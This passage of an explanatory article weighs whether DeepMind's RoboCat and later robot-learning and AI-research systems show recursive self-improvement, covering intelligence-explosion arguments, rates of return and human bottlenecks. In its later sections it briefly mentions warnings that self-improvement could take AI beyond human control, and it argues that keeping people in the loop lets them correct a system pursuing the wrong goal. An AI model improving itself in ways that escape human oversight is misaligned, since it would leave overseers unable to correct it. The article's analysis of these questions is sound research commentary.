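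The robotics company Physical Intelligence took a different approach with its model $\pi^*_{0.6}$, announced in November 2025. _π*0.6_, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, describes a training method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, practice and human corrections. A separate network estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task. Software uses these estimates to label each recorded action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it is better or worse than a set threshold, and the robot model trains on all the labelled actions. During use, the model always receives the "positive" label, which makes it favour the better actions. RECAP can therefore use a bad attempt as an example of what to avoid, whereas RoboCat could only treat it as a good example of how to reach some other scene.

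The tasks are also much harder than lifting fruit. The robots folded varied laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso drinks, with one robot making espresso for 13 hours. On espresso and the varied laundry, adding data from the robots' own deployment more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Amin and colleagues also tested repeated practice. For T-shirt folding, four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human interventions. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. Each round of training started from the original pretrained model because this helped prevent drift over several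 rounds.

Amin and colleagues say the system is "not fully autonomous", since people label the outcomes, step in to correct mistakes and reset the scene. RECAP relies even more directly than RoboCat did on people to judge success.

| | RoboCat | Steps-to-go system | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of practice data | Frozen specialists | The model as it learns | The latest model, with some human corrections |
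| Choice of tasks | DeepMind | Researchers | Researchers |
| Judge of success | Detectors trained on human labels | The model's own predictions | People |
| Parameter updates | After practice ended | Throughout practice | After each batch of practice |
| Repetition | One round | Many short rounds in each run | Two rounds in the tests of repetition |

Work from 2026 extends the loop. *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* describes a model that plans by generating video and repeatedly updates itself on its own attempts. It kept improving over successive rounds in tests that included two tasks on a real arm. *Learning from Fleet Experience* covers learning from the shared experience of 96 robots. *ENPIRE* comes closest to a system that changes its own design. Han and colleagues report that AI agents revise the programs that develop the robot's policy, though the acknowledgements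 thank five people for operating the robots.

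## What does RoboCat show about recursive self-improvement?

RoboCat is weak evidence about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own ability to make further improvements. Recordings from one version helped DeepMind train the next, which probably learned some new tasks more easily. But a single round of this can't show whether such gains build on each other, and people supplied most of what another round would have needed.

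### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

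Good treated the explosion as unquestionable. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks whether the gains would keep coming, using a nuclear chain reaction as an analogy. The reaction depends on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. If $k$ is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. For AI, $k$ stands for how much further improvement each improvement brings. Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" when $k$ is below 1, a gradual "combustion" when it is slightly above 1, and an explosion when it is far above 1.

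The argument needs four premises:

- The system improves whatever produces its improvements.
- Each gain makes the next one easier.
- Gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.
- No fixed input, such as human labour or machine time, holds the process back.

### What the loop could improve

RoboCat's loop changed the model's parameters and added to its training data, so it improved part of what produced its improvements. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list five things a self-improving system might change: its parameters, training data, training objective, architecture and code. They reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that change all five. RoboCat fits their more modest category of self-training on a model's own actions.

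Data is a large part of the problem in robotics, and a better network collects better data. The apple specialist made one successful lift per 52 seconds of practice, while the inverted-pyramid specialist needed about 23 minutes per success. The final generalist built the pyramid about twice as often as the specialist, so at that rate a second round would have yielded a success about every 12 minutes. The generalist did worse than the specialist on the three-block tower, so a second round on that task would have started with a lower success rate unless fine-tuning made up the difference.

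A system that can improve itself won't necessarily improve at a runaway pace. Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Running it on its own code makes it faster, but it still makes the same kinds of changes as before, so running it again adds almost nothing. RoboCat had an advantage over the compiler because each practice attempt provided new information about how objects behave. But like the compiler, it had no way to find a better method of improvement.

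### The virtuous cycle

DeepMind's "virtuous cycle", in which each task learned makes new ones easier to learn, is the best reason to think RoboCat matters for recursive self-improvement. Besides the gains on new tasks, Bousmalis and colleagues report that the final model did better than RoboCat-lim on the block-building tasks both had trained on, so training on the extra tasks helped with the old ones.

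If this continued, a task that takes 1,000 demonstrations today might take 500 after one round and 250 after two. Each specialist would start from a stronger network, succeed more often during practice and record better data for the next generalist. Eventually people might have to supply only a picture of the finished task.

The main difficulty is that people supplied the breadth of tasks. Practice gave the network more examples of tasks that people had already demonstrated, but no new tasks. If breadth speeds up learning, then DeepMind's staff and teleoperators were driving the cycle. The rise from 36% to 74% can't show whether this is true, because practice data was only one of several things DeepMind changed.

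Needing fewer demonstrations would also save little robot time. A thousand 30-second demonstrations take about 8 hours, while 10,000 practice attempts of the same length take about 83 hours. If new tasks needed no demonstrations, the total would fall by only 9%. Wage costs would fall by more, since a person has to steer the arm throughout a demonstration, but people would still have to label episodes for the success detector and train the next model.

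### One gain fits very different futures

Even if RoboCat's practice did make the next task cheaper, one gain says nothing about the size of the next. Imagine a laboratory whose robots learn 100 new tasks a year, and suppose that one round of self-improvement raises this to 110. Let $r$ be the size of each gain divided by the size of the previous one. After $n$ rounds the robots learn

$$A_n = 100 + 10\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1})$$

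tasks a year. The table gives the results for three values of $r$, rounded to whole tasks.

| Each gain, compared with the last | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large ($r = 0.5$) | 110 | 115 | 118 | 120 |
| The same size ($r = 1$) | 110 | 120 | 130 | 200 |
| 50% larger ($r = 1.5$) | 110 | 125 | 148 | 1,233 |

DeepMind ran only one round, and the three laboratories look identical after one round. A second round would have given a first estimate of $r$, though probably a poor one, because Physical Intelligence's two rounds of box assembly were so uneven.

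Self-improvement may bring shrinking returns. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, an AI that invests an amount of work $w$ in itself gets back only $\log(w)$. With $w = 1{,}000$ and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and reinvesting again leaves it at 6.915 to three decimal places. RoboCat's gains on any fixed task are also limited because success rates can't exceed 100%, and it already removed gears in 97% of trials. Some of its progress also came from steps that DeepMind could take only once, such as adding the first recordings of real Panda arms.

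Yudkowsky's reasonable answer to arguments from one-time gains is that every gain is a one-time gain in some sense. Nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new inventions have kept coming. A later version of RoboCat might have benefited just as much from its first recordings of a new hand or kind of object, but somebody would have had to choose the hand or object and make the recordings.

### The limit set by robot time

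Physical robots can only practise in real time. RoboCat's specialists made 12,236 attempts at the inverted pyramid, at 120 seconds each, which took about 408 hours of robot time. The eleven practised tasks together took about 1,260 hours, not counting resets and breakdowns.

The Sawyer arms accounted for about 920 of those hours and the Panda arms for about 340. If all 17 Sawyers and 15 Pandas had run without a break, they would have finished in 54 hours. Teleoperators recorded more than 4,000 hours of demonstrations for the project. At RoboCat's scale, human labour was probably a tighter limit than robot time.

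One way developers can loosen the limit on robot time is to add robots, which shortens each round almost in proportion. A fleet of 96, like the one in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, could make 10,000 half-minute attempts in 52 minutes. The robots would still have to wait between rounds while the new network is trained. A larger fleet also needs more repairs and leaves more objects for someone to pick up off the floor.

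Simulation can run faster than real time and on thousands of computers at once, and it supplied most of RoboCat's episodes, but it can be inaccurate. DeepMind matched the simulated arms to the real ones only coarsely and did not try to make the images realistic, so it still fine-tuned RoboCat-lim on real examples of tasks, such as building a tower, that the network had already learned in simulation.

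Better learning methods reduce the number of attempts a robot needs. A method that needed a tenth as many, used on ten times as many robots, would cut 83 hours of practice to 50 minutes. But people bought RoboCat's robots, built its simulators and designed its learning method, and the self-improvement loop could not improve any of these.

Yudkowsky discusses this kind of delay, in which fast-thinking AI researchers might have to wait while "clumsy robotic hands" carried out their experiments. In the Chicago reactor, a small share of the neutrons came out late, which is why the reaction doubled every two minutes rather than every tenth of a second. Slow equipment could similarly slow AI's growth without stopping it. Yudkowsky adds that if equipment became the bottleneck, a rational developer would spend more on better equipment, although building it would still take longer than rewriting an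 algorithm.

Robots that build robots could loosen the limit much further. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who work with the Oxford research institute Forethought, argue that once AI can automate human labour, robot factories could build more and better robot factories. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, and argue in a forum version of the piece that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully automated factories would follow, and then nanotechnology, with the amount of physical labour eventually doubling in days. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates slower growth, with a fully automated economy's physical output doubling in about a year, based on US government tables of what each industry buys from the others.

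In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for recursive self-improvement may be stronger for physical industry than for software. One possible reason is that a factory that can copy itself needs land, energy and raw materials, but not a new discovery for every doubling.

All these estimates assume AI and robots far more capable than RoboCat, which inserted gears in 77% of trials. If a product needed ten such insertions in a row, with no second tries, a robot that reliable would finish about 7% of the products. RoboCat's results are therefore almost no evidence about whether robots could run a factory, although the industrial argument is a reason not to treat the number of robots as permanently fixed.

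### A dispute over the term

Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include RoboCat. In *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, Woodside (2022) wrote that recursive self-improvement "is already here". His examples include game-playing programs that train against themselves, neural networks that design computer chips, and coding assistants that help the engineers who build AI. Woodside accepted that these processes rely on people, who slow them down, but argued against treating recursive self-improvement as an event that has yet to begin.

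Other definitions exclude RoboCat. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, says the term often refers to the full automation of AI research and development. Weston and Foerster apply it to a system that designs successively more capable versions of itself, which they call "currently theoretical". The test in Wen's survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), depends less on who does the work. A system's gains must strengthen its capacity to produce later gains, and repeated optimisation alone doesn't establish that. RoboCat learned new tasks faster, which hints at such an effect, but DeepMind did not show that practice caused the faster learning.

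Wen's test is the most useful of these for RoboCat. Woodside's usage points to a real trend, but it covers loops with very different prospects. Requiring full automation is too strict, since a loop could speed up a great deal while people still performed a few of its steps. One reader of Woodside's 2022 post suggested calling the existing loops "subcritical", meaning that $k$ is still below 1. That is a reasonable guess for RoboCat, but nobody has measured its $k$.

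Readers of the post also argued over whether such examples favour a gradual or a sudden takeoff, meaning the period in which AI starts to improve very rapidly. Some thought that small, early contributions from AI were what a gradual takeoff would look like. Others replied that believers in a sudden takeoff expected them too. RoboCat's modest gains from its own recordings are also consistent with both views, so its success should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely either kind of takeoff is.

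RoboCat seems to have played little part in the debate about recursive self-improvement. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) is a catalogue of 39 entries for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It gives RoboCat one line, which describes a fine-tuned model whose data helps retrain the base model "in a loop" but doesn't mention that DeepMind had completed only one round. The introduction notes warnings that recursive self-improvement could take AI beyond human control, but the catalogue bases no argument on RoboCat.

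### AI that does AI research

By 2026 the debate is mainly about AI systems that write code, run experiments and help develop their successors. These systems can work on things RoboCat could not change, including training methods and architecture. Coding experiments also don't require a robot arm, and a computer can often check the results.

The evidence for this route is much stronger than anything from RoboCat. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical essay (Salvaggio, 2026), also describes an assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading,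 the company would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help. METR reported substantial uncertainty in the estimate, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence from the published report.

Some experiments let AI modify an AI system directly. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) describes AIDE², a project by the start-up Weco in which one AI agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. Although the underlying language model did not change, the rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years.

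In another project, Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters. *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (王零壹, 2026) reports that the model's score on unseen mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points and that it improved in eight consecutive rounds. Smaller models did not benefit or got worse. Eight rounds are far more informative than RoboCat's one, though the gains could still level off.

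People remain involved in most of this work. 王零壹 reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of code changes went through with very little human interaction. Verification also accounted for 75% to 94% of the "RSI tax", the overhead of running self-improvement loops. RoboCat had a small version of this problem because its success detectors were error-prone.

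Forecasts for full automation differ. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic says it has not reached recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute considers the pace of progress uncertain and sees reasons it could slow down or speed up. Wen finds that systems in limited settings have improved how they produce later updates, but that no study has established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

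The question of returns is the same as for RoboCat. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours asks whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, would at least double their quality. If it would, a growing population of AI researchers could keep doubling until it ran into some other limit. Estimates from past research allow for less than a doubling in quality, but 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance the true figure is higher. METR's estimate can't answer this by itself, because a doubling of the pace in one year doesn't show how hard the next doubling will be.

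AI agents that do research, like those in *ENPIRE*, could also speed up robot learning by finding a method that needs fewer attempts, which RoboCat's loop could never do. But robots would still have to test the method in real time.

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, argue that developers should build AI specifically to help human researchers choose problems, design experiments and interpret results, rather than try to remove people from AI research. They call this "co-improvement". They expect it to be faster than full automation because people and AI currently have different strengths. They also think it would be safer, since people would have more chances to notice and correct a system that was pursuing the wrong goal.

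The claim about safety is easier to defend than the claim about speed. As AI gets better at research, human review may delay more work than it improves, and a laboratory that kept people involved could fall behind one that didn't. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to surpass people at every task in the long run. DeepMind did not have to choose whether to keep people involved in RoboCat's loop, because it could not run without them.
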